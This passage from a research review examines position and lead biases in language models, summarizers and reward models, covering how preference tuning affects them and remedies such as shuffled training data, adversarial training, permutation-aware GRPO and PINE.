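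Of the possible explanations for the 2019 results, a preference for text that was easy to check fits the evidence best, and accuracy was a legitimate part of that text's appeal. Poor references and truncation help explain why lead-3 beat the human summaries of news, but they cannot easily explain a 97% preference on Reddit. Raters may also have liked the opening for its own sake, but neither experiment tested this directly.

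### How people rate summaries now

Recent human evaluations differ on whether models or people write better summaries. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), human-written summaries usually did better. The study compared human-written reference summaries with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models. The 1,820 sources included Chinese novels, groups of news articles, scientific papers, recorded talks and European Union laws. Three people rated each set of summaries without knowing who or what had written them.

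Raters ranked the human summary higher 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the collection. They found the human summaries more informative and more faithful to the source, but the GPT-5.4 and Claude summaries more coherent. The researchers also had people write 120 new summaries, which no model could have seen in training, and the human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew. As in 2020, the researchers selected raters carefully. Only 167 of 787 candidates passed a test of agreement with experts.

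Doctors' ratings are more mixed. Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, asked emergency physicians to compare one-sentence patient summaries by GPT-4o with those that doctors had written at the time. The physicians preferred the model's summary in 50.5% of 99 cases and the doctor's in 38.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated the model's summaries clearly higher for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. But they judged both summaries against notes from an earlier hospital stay, while the doctor who wrote the original had also seen the patient. A correct detail from that meeting could look unsupported, much as a news highlight can when the headline it draws on is missing.

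In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), human summaries were slightly ahead and the top choice in 52% of responses, with Claude Sonnet second. The specialists correctly identified the human summary 64% of the time, so they were not fully blind to its origin. A Dutch hospital's evaluation from April 2025, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, found equal total scores across 292 pairs of summaries. The AI summaries were more concise but less complete, and both reviewers trusted them in 85.3% of cases, compared with 95.5% for the physicians' summaries. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* found the opposite trade-off in simulated primary care records, where the AI summaries omitted less but included more superfluous material.

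Only one of these results concerns position. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that models follow the source's order more closely than people do. A summary can follow that order and still cover every part evenly, so this finding is not evidence of lead bias. The ratings also don't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because raters saw summaries only from finished models.

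## Do position biases in current models survive preference tuning?

Position biases often survive training, and finished models still depend on order in some tasks, but researchers have hardly measured what preference tuning alone does to these biases. In comparisons of base and tuned models, tuning has mostly left the bias in place or weakened it. These comparisons do not isolate preference tuning, and the studies that do mostly measure other biases, such as repeatedly giving the same answer. No published study seems to have followed one source-position bias through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, or to have tested whether preference tuning strengthens primacy.

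### Base and tuned models on the same test

In 2023, Liu and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning might cause part of the lost-in-the-middle effect. Fine-tuning examples usually put the instruction first, which could teach a model to give more weight to the start of its input. They repeated their 20-passage test on MPT-30B, the base version of MPT-30B-Instruct, and found the same U-shaped curve, so instruction tuning had not created the effect. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy at every position and narrowed the gap between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4.

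They also compared three sizes of Llama 2, each with and without the training that made it a chat model.

| Llama 2 model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | Best near the end, with little primacy | Much the same |
| 13B | U-shaped, with a 20-point gap | U-shaped, with a 10-point gap |
| 70B | U-shaped | Much the same |

The shape of the curve depended on model size, and tuning narrowed the gap only at 13B. The chat versions had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the narrowing cannot be attributed to either one alone. Tuning also made all three models much more accurate, and some of the improvement at 13B may come from answering better in general. Tuning did not visibly strengthen primacy at any size.

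The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open multilingual models, reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions. All the models favored the first option, but the instruction-tuned versions did so less than their base models.

Current models have much flatter curves than the models of 2023, but preference tuning need not be the reason. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed the base model Hunyuan-A13B through extra pretraining on long inputs. On inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the model had most trouble predicting an answer when the relevant text stood 30% to 80% of the way through. This weakness shrank a good deal as the extra pretraining went on, before any instruction or preference tuning. (At the very start of pretraining, Chowdhury saw the middle lose influence relative to the end over the first 100 steps.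 That was a measure of influence in a network that had barely begun to learn.)

### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a design they call cross-tuning to separate the effects of the base model from those of the tuning data. They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the instruction collections their developers had originally tuned them on, Tulu-2 for OLMo and Flan for T5. They trained each base model on each collection three times with different random seeds, which made twelve models.

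They then measured 32 cognitive biases in every model, on a scale from −1 to 1. Scores should be similar among models tuned on the same collection if the tuning data caused the biases, and among models with the same base if pretraining did.

The models grouped mainly by base model. The silhouette score, which measures grouping, is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 for meaningless ones. The score was 0.104 when the models were sorted by base model, 0.028 when sorted by tuning data, and 0.014 when sorted at random. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets also grouped by base model.

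Pretraining clearly mattered more than the instructions, but 0.104 is a low score, and much of the variation had other sources, including chance. One OLMo model tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53 for status-quo bias, and another that differed only in its random seed scored 0.27. T5 and OLMo also differ in more than their pretraining text, since T5's encoder uses context from both directions and OLMo uses only preceding context. This is less of a problem in the replication, because Llama 2 and Mistral both use only preceding context.

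None of the 32 biases is positional. The closest is anchoring, which means relying too much on information that comes first. In one test, the model is asked whether it would allocate more than 74% of a budget, and then how much it would allocate. Average anchoring scores were 0.04 and 0.08 for the two sets of OLMo models, and 0.15 and 0.18 for the two sets of T5 models. These averages fit the general pattern, but the scores varied so much between seeds that the fit could be chance. The test also compares prompts with and without the number, and doesn't vary the number's position.

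An earlier paper, *Instructed to Bias* (2023), seems to contradict this. It reports that models tuned on instructions or human preferences mostly had much stronger biases than their base models, which had little or none. Both results can hold if pretraining largely determines which biases a model tends to have and tuning determines how strongly they appear. Itzhak and colleagues interpret their own results roughly this way. But they did no preference tuning, so their experiment cannot show whether tuning on raters' choices would have as limited an influence as instruction tuning did.

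### Following one model through its stages

The nonprofit Ai2 publishes a version of its OLMo models after each stage of training, so anyone can compare a model just before and just after preference tuning. Three recent studies did this for biases unrelated to position and got three different results.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, gave Olmo-3-7B 4,442 arbitrary choices, such as picking a random popular butterfly, and repeated each one 30 times. They counted a choice as biased if one answer made up more than 65% of the replies. The share of biased choices was 17.8% in the base model, 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 46.2% after DPO. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers raised it to 51.5%.

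Preference tuning therefore made the model more repetitive, as the theory of typicality bias would predict, but it did more than strengthen the biases left by pretraining. The researchers also put each question into 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. "Monarch" still appeared in 93% of the replies, but the number 42 fell to 13%, from 73% of the replies to a plain request for a random number. Biases that survived rewording rose only from 9.8% of all choices in the base model to 12.6% in the final model, so nearly all the growth was in answers that depended on the wording. Those answers were also less likely to be inherited from the base model. Among the supervised model's most wording-dependent biases, only 20.7% had the same most common answer as in the base model, compared with 62.3% of its most stable ones.

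*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found a sharper effect of DPO. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, a preference for harmless options hardly changed from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, then jumped at DPO. In OLMo 3 32B Think, which went through the same sequence of stages, it never appeared. The Instruct model's preference data compared chat answers, while the Think model's compared the output of a strong reasoner with that of a weak one. The two models differ in other ways too, but the most likely explanation is that the effect came from what the preference pairs compared, not from DPO as a method.

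Social stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B hardly changed after supervised fine-tuning. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports an overall score on a standard test of 0.591 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.599 after DPO and 0.594 after further reinforcement learning.

A positional bias could follow any of these courses. The contrast between the Instruct and Think models suggests that the outcome depends on whether the preference pairs favor one position, as the formula for ideal tuning also implies.

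### A judge that leans more on order

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) comes closest to tracking a positional bias through each stage of training, though its question was whether training that makes a model's writing more predictable also makes the model prefer predictable writing. Models from each training stage of two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, wrote short stories and then judged pairs of stories by the other family.

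The stories became more predictable after supervised fine-tuning. Their per-token surprisal under a base model from the other family fell by 9.2% for OLMo-2 and 24.9% for Zephyr. DPO did not lower it further (the total reductions after DPO were 7.0% and 24.0%), though under each family's own final model, the DPO stories were more predictable than the supervised ones.

Training added little typicality bias to the models' judgments of stories. When asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story was even one percentage point stronger than its base model's. But the test used only ten writing prompts, so an increase of up to about five points is possible for the pairs that differed most.

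OLMo-2 and Zephyr were both more sensitive to order after DPO than their base models were when asked which of two stories was more creative. Swapping the stories changed the OLMo-2 base model's probability of choosing a given story by 0.15 on average, compared with 0.38 after DPO. For Zephyr, the average change was 0.15 in the base model, 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.21 after DPO, so the increase came during the preference stage.

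This result is tentative because the trained judges handled the word "creative" badly. When asked which text was more creative, both base models could distinguish a story from the same words in random order, but every trained judge failed that check, and Zephyr's supervised version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. All the judges passed when asked which story was better, but the paper doesn't report the order effect at each training stage for that question.

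The trained judges also gave more decisive verdicts, and a more decisive judge's verdicts shift more in response to any influence, including order. From the base model to the final one, the spread of the verdicts grew about 1.8-fold for OLMo-2 and the order effect grew 2.5-fold. For Zephyr, the spread grew 2.1-fold and the order effect only 1.4-fold. Greater decisiveness could therefore explain all of the increase in Zephyr's order effect, but probably not all of the increase in OLMo-2's.

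### Position bias in reward models

If preference tuning teaches a position bias, the reward model is an obvious place for it to start. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models that score near the top of a standard benchmark and an older one built on DeBERTa.

These reward models score each answer separately, but their input also includes the user's request, which may contain a list. In the multiple-choice test, the request had options labeled A to D, and the answers took the form "The answer is B", followed by the option's text. The correct option appeared in each position in turn, and accuracy was how often the reward model scored the correct answer highest. In the free-form test, the request listed the options in an ordinary sentence, with the correct one either first or last.

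The figures in the table are averages over four sets of questions, in percentage points. The multiple-choice figures are the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, and the free-form figures are the gap in accuracy between the first and last positions. "After" means after the correction explained below.

| Reward model | Favors | Multiple choice, before | After | Free-form, before | After |
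|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Last | 22.3 | 6.4 | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | First | 9.8 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | First | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 4.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | First | 8.3 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | First | 4.5 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 6.0 |

These averages combine subjects with very different gaps. In the free-form test, Skywork-Llama-8B had a gap of 24.3 points on school math but only 1.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A reward model cannot work through a calculation before it scores a bare answer, so position may have more influence on the score.

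The four recent reward models started as left-to-right language models and all favor the first option over the last, while DeBERTa, which reads in both directions, favors the last. The causal mask would explain this difference if it gave the start of the input an advantage, but DeBERTa also differs in age, size and training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The correction removes information about position from inside the reward model. Just before it computes a score, the model represents the request and answer as a vector h. Fein and colleagues averaged this vector over examples in which the correct option came first, did the same for examples in which it came last, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that roughly stands for "the chosen option came first". They then subtracted the part of h that lies along p:

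h_new = h − (p · h) p

If h is (3, 4) and p is (1, 0), the new vector is (0, 4). This removes the first component's contribution to the score and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers needed to remove one such direction for the free-form test. For multiple choice, they removed several at once to cover the four answer positions.

The linear correction removed about 70% of DeBERTa's bias in multiple choice and almost half of it in the free-form test. Among the recent reward models, no average bias fell by more than about a quarter, and Skywork-Llama-8B's multiple-choice bias did not fall at all. Average accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 dropped only slightly after the correction, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues class position bias among the simple biases that a linear correction can handle, but their figures support this much better for DeBERTa than for the reward models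 that developers would use today.

### How a reward model could pass the bias on

Suppose a user lists four restaurants and asks which would suit a family dinner. Two are equally suitable, and the reference policy picks each equally often. If the reward model adds 0.1 to any answer that names the earlier of the two, then with β = 0.1 the ideal tuned model picks the earlier one 73% of the time. If the later one is better by 0.05, the tuned model still picks the worse one 62% of the time.

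Showing raters the candidate answers in random order would not prevent this, because the bonus depends on the order of the restaurants in the request, which is the same for both answers. The reward model may also favor the same positions as the model it trains, since both usually begin as language models pretrained on similar text.

The size of the effect in practice is unknown. Fein and colleagues measured accuracy, not the size of the bonus in units of reward. Reward scales also differ between models. On RewardBench 2, preferred answers scored 2.8 higher than rejected ones with AllenAI-Llama-8B and 10.7 higher with Skywork-Qwen-8B. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model against any of the five reward models, so it is only a prediction that the bias would transfer to one. They also tested lists of options, not documents, and a reward model that favors the first option may not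 favor summaries built from an article's opening.

Training can also reduce an order bias in a rater. *Writing-Zero* (2025) describes a generative reward model that reads two answers together and scores them. After initial fine-tuning, the model tended to favor the later answer. During reinforcement learning, the share of verdicts for the earlier answer moved toward 50%. Training that rewards correct verdicts should weaken this bias, because a fixed preference for one position leads to errors. But order may still have affected individual verdicts. The share also kept varying between batches, though less after the researchers added a separate correction.

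### Order effects in finished models

Finished models still show order effects in their own choices. *Primacy Effect of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that ChatGPT tended to choose labels listed early in the prompt. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found less uniform biases when models write multiple-choice questions. Llama models tend to make A the correct answer, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favor B, and Gemini models favor B and C. Nearly all of them make D the correct answer too rarely. When the options have no letters, the models put the correct answer first more often.

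Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found in *Fragile Preferences* that the direction of position bias can depend on how good the options are. They had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between resumes for a job and between paint colors for a child's room, in every order. The models favored whichever option came first when the options were good, and whichever came later when they were poor. The quality level at which the preference switched varied. For resumes, Llama 3 8B favored the first one in the top two of four quality levels, while GPT-4o-mini did so only in the top level.

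With three options, two of the models sometimes favored the middle one. At the most predictable setting, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle one of three plain colors. Yin and colleagues know of no reports that people favor the middle option or switch from favoring the first to favoring the last. That may overstate the contrast, since marketing researchers have found that shoppers often favor the middle one of several similar products. The switch is harder to explain as a habit copied from people. Yin and colleagues suggest that models compare each option with an implicit standard, which exaggerates the merits of the first good option and the faults of the first poor one, but have not tested this.

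The order of the options sometimes overrode the models' color preferences. At the predictable setting, the models chose colors by position at least 98% of the time. When the researchers repeated the questions with more randomness to reveal weaker preferences, the model preferred one of the two colors in eight of twelve cases. These cases are not typical, because the researchers deliberately selected pairs in which neither color won consistently.

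All three models are old, and the study included no base models, so it shows only that order effects were present after tuning. It also complicates comparisons between training stages, because if tuning changed how highly a model rates the options, its order effect could change direction without any training to favor a position.

### The missing experiment

The OLMo models would make it fairly easy to test directly how preference tuning affects a positional bias. Researchers could run the 20-passage test on the base, supervised and DPO versions of one model. Because base models follow instructions poorly, measuring the probability each version assigns to the correct answer would be fairer than grading what it writes. For lead bias, researchers could show each version a few worked examples, have it summarize articles whose main facts come late, and record which parts of the articles the summaries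 draw on.

That would show whether a bias changes at the preference stage, but not whether the raters caused the change. To find out, researchers could start from one supervised model and run DPO twice, once on ordinary pairs of summaries and once on pairs in which both summaries draw equally on the article's opening. If only the ordinary pairs made the model rely more on openings, the cause would be a preference in the data for summaries that draw more on the opening.

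## What removes a positional shortcut, and at what cost?

Training a model on examples where the needed information can appear anywhere in the input removes much of the lost-in-the-middle effect. A change to the attention mechanism can make the order of separate documents irrelevant. Lead bias within a single news article is harder to remove, partly because the opening is usually the best guide to the story, so a summarizer that ignores position loses accuracy. Remedies that rely on raters to choose the better answer also preserve any preference the raters have for openings.

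### Early attempts with news summarizers

Grenander and colleagues tried two remedies on BanditSum, a network trained with reinforcement learning to pick the article sentences with the best ROUGE score. The first was to train it on shuffled articles for two passes through the data and then on normal articles for two more. This did not help, as 70.8% of BanditSum's picks matched those of lead-3, which takes an article's first three sentences, compared with 69.9% without the shuffled stage. The network apparently learned the shortcut once training switched to normal articles, where position is useful.

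The second remedy added a term to the training loss. It is the KL divergence between each sentence's overlap with the human summary, converted into shares that add up to 1, and the network's own scores. A useful sentence far down the article therefore affects training even if the network would never have picked it. The match with lead-3 fell to 65.1%, and the average ROUGE score rose by 0.15 points.

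Xing, Xiao and Carenini (2021), in *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning*, tried to remove information about position from inside the network. Their summarizer, a transformer, turns each sentence into a vector. A second network, the adversary, predicts from that vector which tenth of the article the sentence came from. Training alternates between two steps:

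1. Hold the summarizer fixed and train the adversary to predict positions.
2. Hold the adversary fixed and train the summarizer to keep picking good sentences while pushing the adversary's predictions toward an even spread over the ten parts.

With only one adversary, the summarizer began to encode position in a different form, so the researchers trained several.

The table shows average ROUGE scores on CNN/Daily Mail articles whose best summary sentences come early, in the middle or late, with 100 articles in each group. The two teams' groups differ slightly, and the last row uses Grenander and colleagues' groups.

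| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanditSum | 43.1 | 32.7 | 21.6 |
| BanditSum with the overlap term | 42.6 | 33.1 | 22.0 |
| Transformer | 44.3 | 31.9 | 22.7 |
| Transformer with the adversary | 42.7 | 32.2 | 22.9 |
| Best possible sentences | 50.5 | 47.9 | 42.2 |

On the late articles, the adversary raised both summarizers' scores by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, though they had started more than 20 points below the best possible choice. On the early articles, it lowered their scores by 0.5 and 1.6 points. Over the whole CNN/Daily Mail test set, it lowered scores by just 0.1 points. It also raised the transformer's score on XSum, which was not in its training data, from 10.3 to 10.6.

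### Spreading the evidence through long inputs

Ordinary training data may teach models to neglect the middle of their input. An, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried to correct this in *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on different data. They had GPT-4-Turbo write questions about 128-token snippets of web text, then placed each snippet at random among others in an input of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens.

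On three retrieval tasks with 32,000-token inputs, the model's average score rose from 47.3 to 85.9, and the gap between its scores at the best and worst positions narrowed from 56.2 points to 13.9. Its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU hardly changed. But the training took 1.4 million long examples and about 300 GPU-days.

It also barely improved the model's summaries. ROUGE scores on three collections of long documents rose by 0.1 to 0.5 points, while the score on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, rose from 20.8 to 39.0. ROUGE does not measure where a summary's content comes from, so lead bias may have changed without affecting the score. Still, finding a requested fact seems to be a different skill from deciding which facts are important enough to include in a summary.

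*Never Lost in the Middle* (2023) reports about 99% accuracy at every position after similar training. But long training examples alone are not enough. *LongCrafter* (2026) reports that accuracy fell as the evidence moved later for models trained on other long-context datasets, to about 71% in one case and 40% in another. Models trained on LongCrafter's own data stayed close to perfect.

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's output or its own, needs much less data. In *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) put the document containing the answer first, where their models did best, and recorded the model's answer with its probabilities for each token. They then moved the document and trained the model to reproduce those probabilities. This method, Pos2Distill, brought Mistral-7B's average accuracy to about 70% with 250 training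 examples.

In *Make Position Uninformative*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a different target, the answer the model gives when it receives only the right document. They put that document at a random position among 20 documents, shuffle the others, and train the model to give the same answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by the position of the right document. The two studies graded answers differently, so only the changes within each model are comparable.

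| | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 72.5 | 62.3 | 60.7 | 63.9 | 64.9 |
| After Pos2Distill | 70.5 | 70.7 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 58.0 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 58.0 |
| After Ma and colleagues' method | 55.1 | 57.0 | 61.1 | 64.5 | 65.7 |

Both methods raised accuracy in the middle and lowered it slightly at the start, though Vicuna's drop there could be chance. Pos2Distill includes a term in the training loss to protect the first position. Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy there fell from 73.6% to 69.9% with that term and to 64.5% without it. Vicuna's gap between best and worst positions narrowed only from 11.3 points to 10.6, because its accuracy now rises toward the end. Ma and colleagues trace this rise to Vicuna's position encoding, and some of the newer models they tested ended up with almost the same accuracy at every position. All the models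 in these two studies are several generations old.

### Why the other documents need shuffling too

Moving the right document around is not enough if the other documents keep the order in which a search engine ranked them. Ma and colleagues show this with Bayes' rule. For a perfectly trained reader, the probability that the document in place j contains the answer is proportional to

π(j) × F_answer(x) / F_j(x)

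Here π(j) is the share of training examples with the answer in place j, F_answer(x) is how often an answer document looks like document x, and F_j(x) is how often a wrong document in place j looks like it. Suppose 80% of answer documents closely match the question, as do 40% of wrong documents ranked first and 10% of those ranked last. A close match gets a factor of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 in first place and 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 in last place. The reader therefore learns to give a close match four times as much weight in last place as in first, even if the answer is equally likely to be anywhere. Shuffling makes F_j the same in every place, so the factor no longer depends on position.

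The experiments support this, as did those on search systems, where the bias followed the training data. Vicuna scored 53.3% in its worst position after fine-tuning on correct answers with documents in ranked order, and 62.2% after fine-tuning on the same questions with the documents shuffled.

For Vicuna, training on correct answers worked about as well as training on the model's own answers, so the shuffling probably caused most of the improvement. But training on a model's own answers changes it less in other respects. On LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.5 points with its own answers and about three times as much with the correct ones. Training Vicuna took 51 minutes on one GPU.

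### Preference pairs in which the shortcut loses

Ordinary preference pairs may do little about position. Wang, Xiong and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had tuned with DPO for long-document reasoning. Its accuracy still varied by 10.1 points with the placement of the two documents it needed, compared with 11.6 points for the original model and 4.8 after Pos2Distill. (The DPO figure is uncertain, because the published table repeats the same four scores for two different arrangements.)

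In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) added training pairs to break the link between raters' choices and five stylistic features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In a sample of their reward models' training data, raters had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had a list. The researchers took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label, so the answer with the feature always lost in the new pairs.

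After training on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down by 6.9 percentage points. The gap between how often the models preferred the answer with the feature and how often people did fell by 10.6 points, to 10.0. Overall accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark hardly changed.

The averages hide two failures, because the reward models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Before this training, the models favored lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so training them to penalize both increased the disagreement.

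A positional version would keep the two summaries the same and move the key fact within the article. For example, the key fact in a report on a factory fire might be that an inspector had warned the owners. One copy of the report would give the warning in the second sentence and a routine detail about the building in paragraph twelve, and the other copy would swap them. Summary A reports the warning and summary B reports the routine detail, so A is better for both copies.

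Suppose, as in the earlier example of a confused reward model, that the model gives a points for the key fact and c points for drawing on the opening. Summary A's advantage over B is then

- a + c when the warning is in the opening
- a − c when the warning is in paragraph twelve

If the labels give A an advantage of 0.4 in both versions, the only solution is a = 0.4 and c = 0, so the reward must depend on the fact and not on its position.

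Using only the second version would repeat the mistake made with lists. The data would then determine only that a − c = 0.4, which also holds when a = 0 and c = −0.4. A reward model with those values would simply penalize openings. On an ordinary news story, where the opening has the key fact, ideal tuning with β = 0.1 would cut the share of summaries drawn from the opening from 60% to 2.7%, even though those summaries are better.

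Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for summaries. A moved sentence may not make sense in its new place, so someone would have to repair the text. Reports with self-contained sections would be easier to use than news stories. Subtracting the direction that represents position inside a reward model requires no new pairs, but this did little for recent reward models.

### Rewarding the same choice in either order

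In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose the same answer regardless of the order of the options. They adapted GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model responds to a prompt several times and training favors the responses with above-average rewards.

Suppose a judge always picks the first of two answers. With the answers in a given order, its verdicts are either all right or all wrong. They therefore earn the same reward, so none is above average and ordinary GRPO learns nothing. Zheng and colleagues average the rewards over both orders. The right verdicts are then above average and the wrong ones below it, which pushes the judge away from choosing by position. Zheng and colleagues also reward verdicts that agree across the two orders.

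On MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B originally gave the same verdict in both orders for 25.2% of pairs. Ordinary GRPO raised this to 80.6%, and the new method raised it to 88.0%. Accuracy rose from 59.6% to 75.7% with ordinary GRPO and to 77.6% with the new method, so most of the improvement came from ordinary training on correct labels. The new method needs two versions of each comparison, or five of each multiple-choice question. Zheng and colleagues note that the method is hard to extend to open-ended writing, where whether two long answers mean the same thing is less clear.

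### Making order irrelevant at inference

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, changed how a trained model processes its input, without further training. Normally, a document's tokens can attend to earlier documents but not later ones. Their method, PINE, lets every document attend to every other. It then uses attention to estimate how relevant the documents are to one another and gives the most relevant ones the nearest positions. As a result, the documents' original order doesn't affect the output.

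PINE raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy at choosing the better of two answers from 76.0% to 77.4%, and from 78.9% to 87.6% on reasoning problems. On questions about a set of documents, it scored 1.2 points above normal inference with 10 documents and 2.0 points below it with 20. With PINE, judging a pair of answers took about twice as long as normal, and answering from 20 documents took about eight times as long, though the researchers had not optimized their code.

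PINE cannot correct lead bias within an article because it keeps the word order inside each document, which the text needs to make sense.

Tree attention, which needs less computation, lets each option attend to the question but not to the other options. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared eight remedies for order effects in models that choose from a list in a single step. Tree attention removed the effect of order completely. Average accuracy did not fall when the model was trained with tree attention, but fell by 1.1 points when the researchers added it after training. Training on reshuffled options had little effect. The right answers in the training data were already spread evenly over all positions, so balanced data can evidently leave individual choices dependent on order.

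Cutting attention between options may be less suitable for comparing long answers. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with Llama 3 8B as a judge, accuracy fell from 64.8% to between 60.8% and 61.9%. Another method at inference is to let the model reason before it answers. This lengthens the output, but it flattened the curves of the two DeepSeek models tested earlier.

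### When position is real evidence

Over-correction happens when a remedy makes a model ignore position on a task where position is informative. In the invented example of news training, each of an article's first three sentences has a 50% chance of belonging in the summary, and each of the other fifteen has a 10% chance. Suppose a sentence's content triples its odds of belonging. The correct probability is 75% for an opening sentence and 25% for a later one. A summarizer that ignores position has to give both 37.5%, which is too low for the opening sentence and too high for the later one.

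Removing positional cues can also lower the scores of real summarizers. When Grenander and colleagues trained BanditSum only on articles with shuffled sentences, it scored about 30 whatever the sentence order of the test articles. Its score on normal articles was 30.9, lower than both the 33.9 it reached after normal training and the 32.7 for lead-3. Removing the position encoding from Xing and colleagues' transformer lowered its score on CNN/Daily Mail from 32.3 to 29.2 but raised it on XSum from 10.3 to 11.4.

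Position is also informative in search results, because a good search engine puts the best documents first. *CORD* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model to give the same output whether documents were in ranked or random order. The model's score fell from 41.3 to 36.9 on MS MARCO, a collection with a reliable ranking, but rose from 56.5 to 57.9 on a collection whose order carried no information.

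The paper's solution keeps the top of the ranking and shuffles only the documents below it when this gives the correct answer a higher probability than a full shuffle. It scored 44.7 and 58.7 on the two collections. But on MS MARCO, simply training on the correct answers with both ranked and shuffled documents scored 44.5. The harm therefore came from requiring the same output for a good ranking and a random one, not from the shuffled examples themselves.

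*RoToR* (2025) runs an order-invariant model and a normal one on the same input and uses the more confident answer, after adding a small bonus to the normal model's confidence score. This lets order matter on some inputs and not on others, but it requires two models' worth of computation. For news, Grenander and colleagues suggest that a summarizer could learn to predict when the lead is a sufficient summary and when to look further down the article.

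### When the raters favor openings too

Whether a remedy works with biased raters depends on where it gets its correct answers. Training on long inputs with evidence in random places does not need raters, because the person or program that wrote each question also determined its answer. Pairs with a moved fact can also work without raters if the developer decides in advance which fact is most important.

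Most of the other remedies pass on the raters' bias. Grenander and colleagues' overlap term rewards similarity to human summaries, including any over-reliance on the opening. Swapping the candidates, rewarding consistent verdicts and using PINE in a judge remove only the effect of which summary comes first, not a preference for openings. Bharadwaj and colleagues' measure has a similar limit, because it counts a reward model as well calibrated when its preferences match people's.

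Raters can still be useful if they judge both versions of the moved-fact article. Suppose summary A is better by 0.3, but raters give a bonus of 0.5 to whichever summary draws on the opening. When the warning comes first, A's advantage is 0.8 and raters choose it 69% of the time. When the warning comes late, A's advantage is −0.2 and they choose it 45% of the time. Half the sum of the two advantages is the quality gap, 0.3, and half their difference is the bonus, 0.5. A developer could then subtract the bonus from the reward.

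Correcting the model before preference tuning has a limited effect. In the earlier example, tuning on raters' 55% preference for summaries from the opening raised the share of those summaries from 60% to 91.7%. If other training had first halved that share to 30%, the same tuning would raise it to 76%. A developer with such raters would need to correct the preference data or the reward model, or retrain the model after preference tuning.
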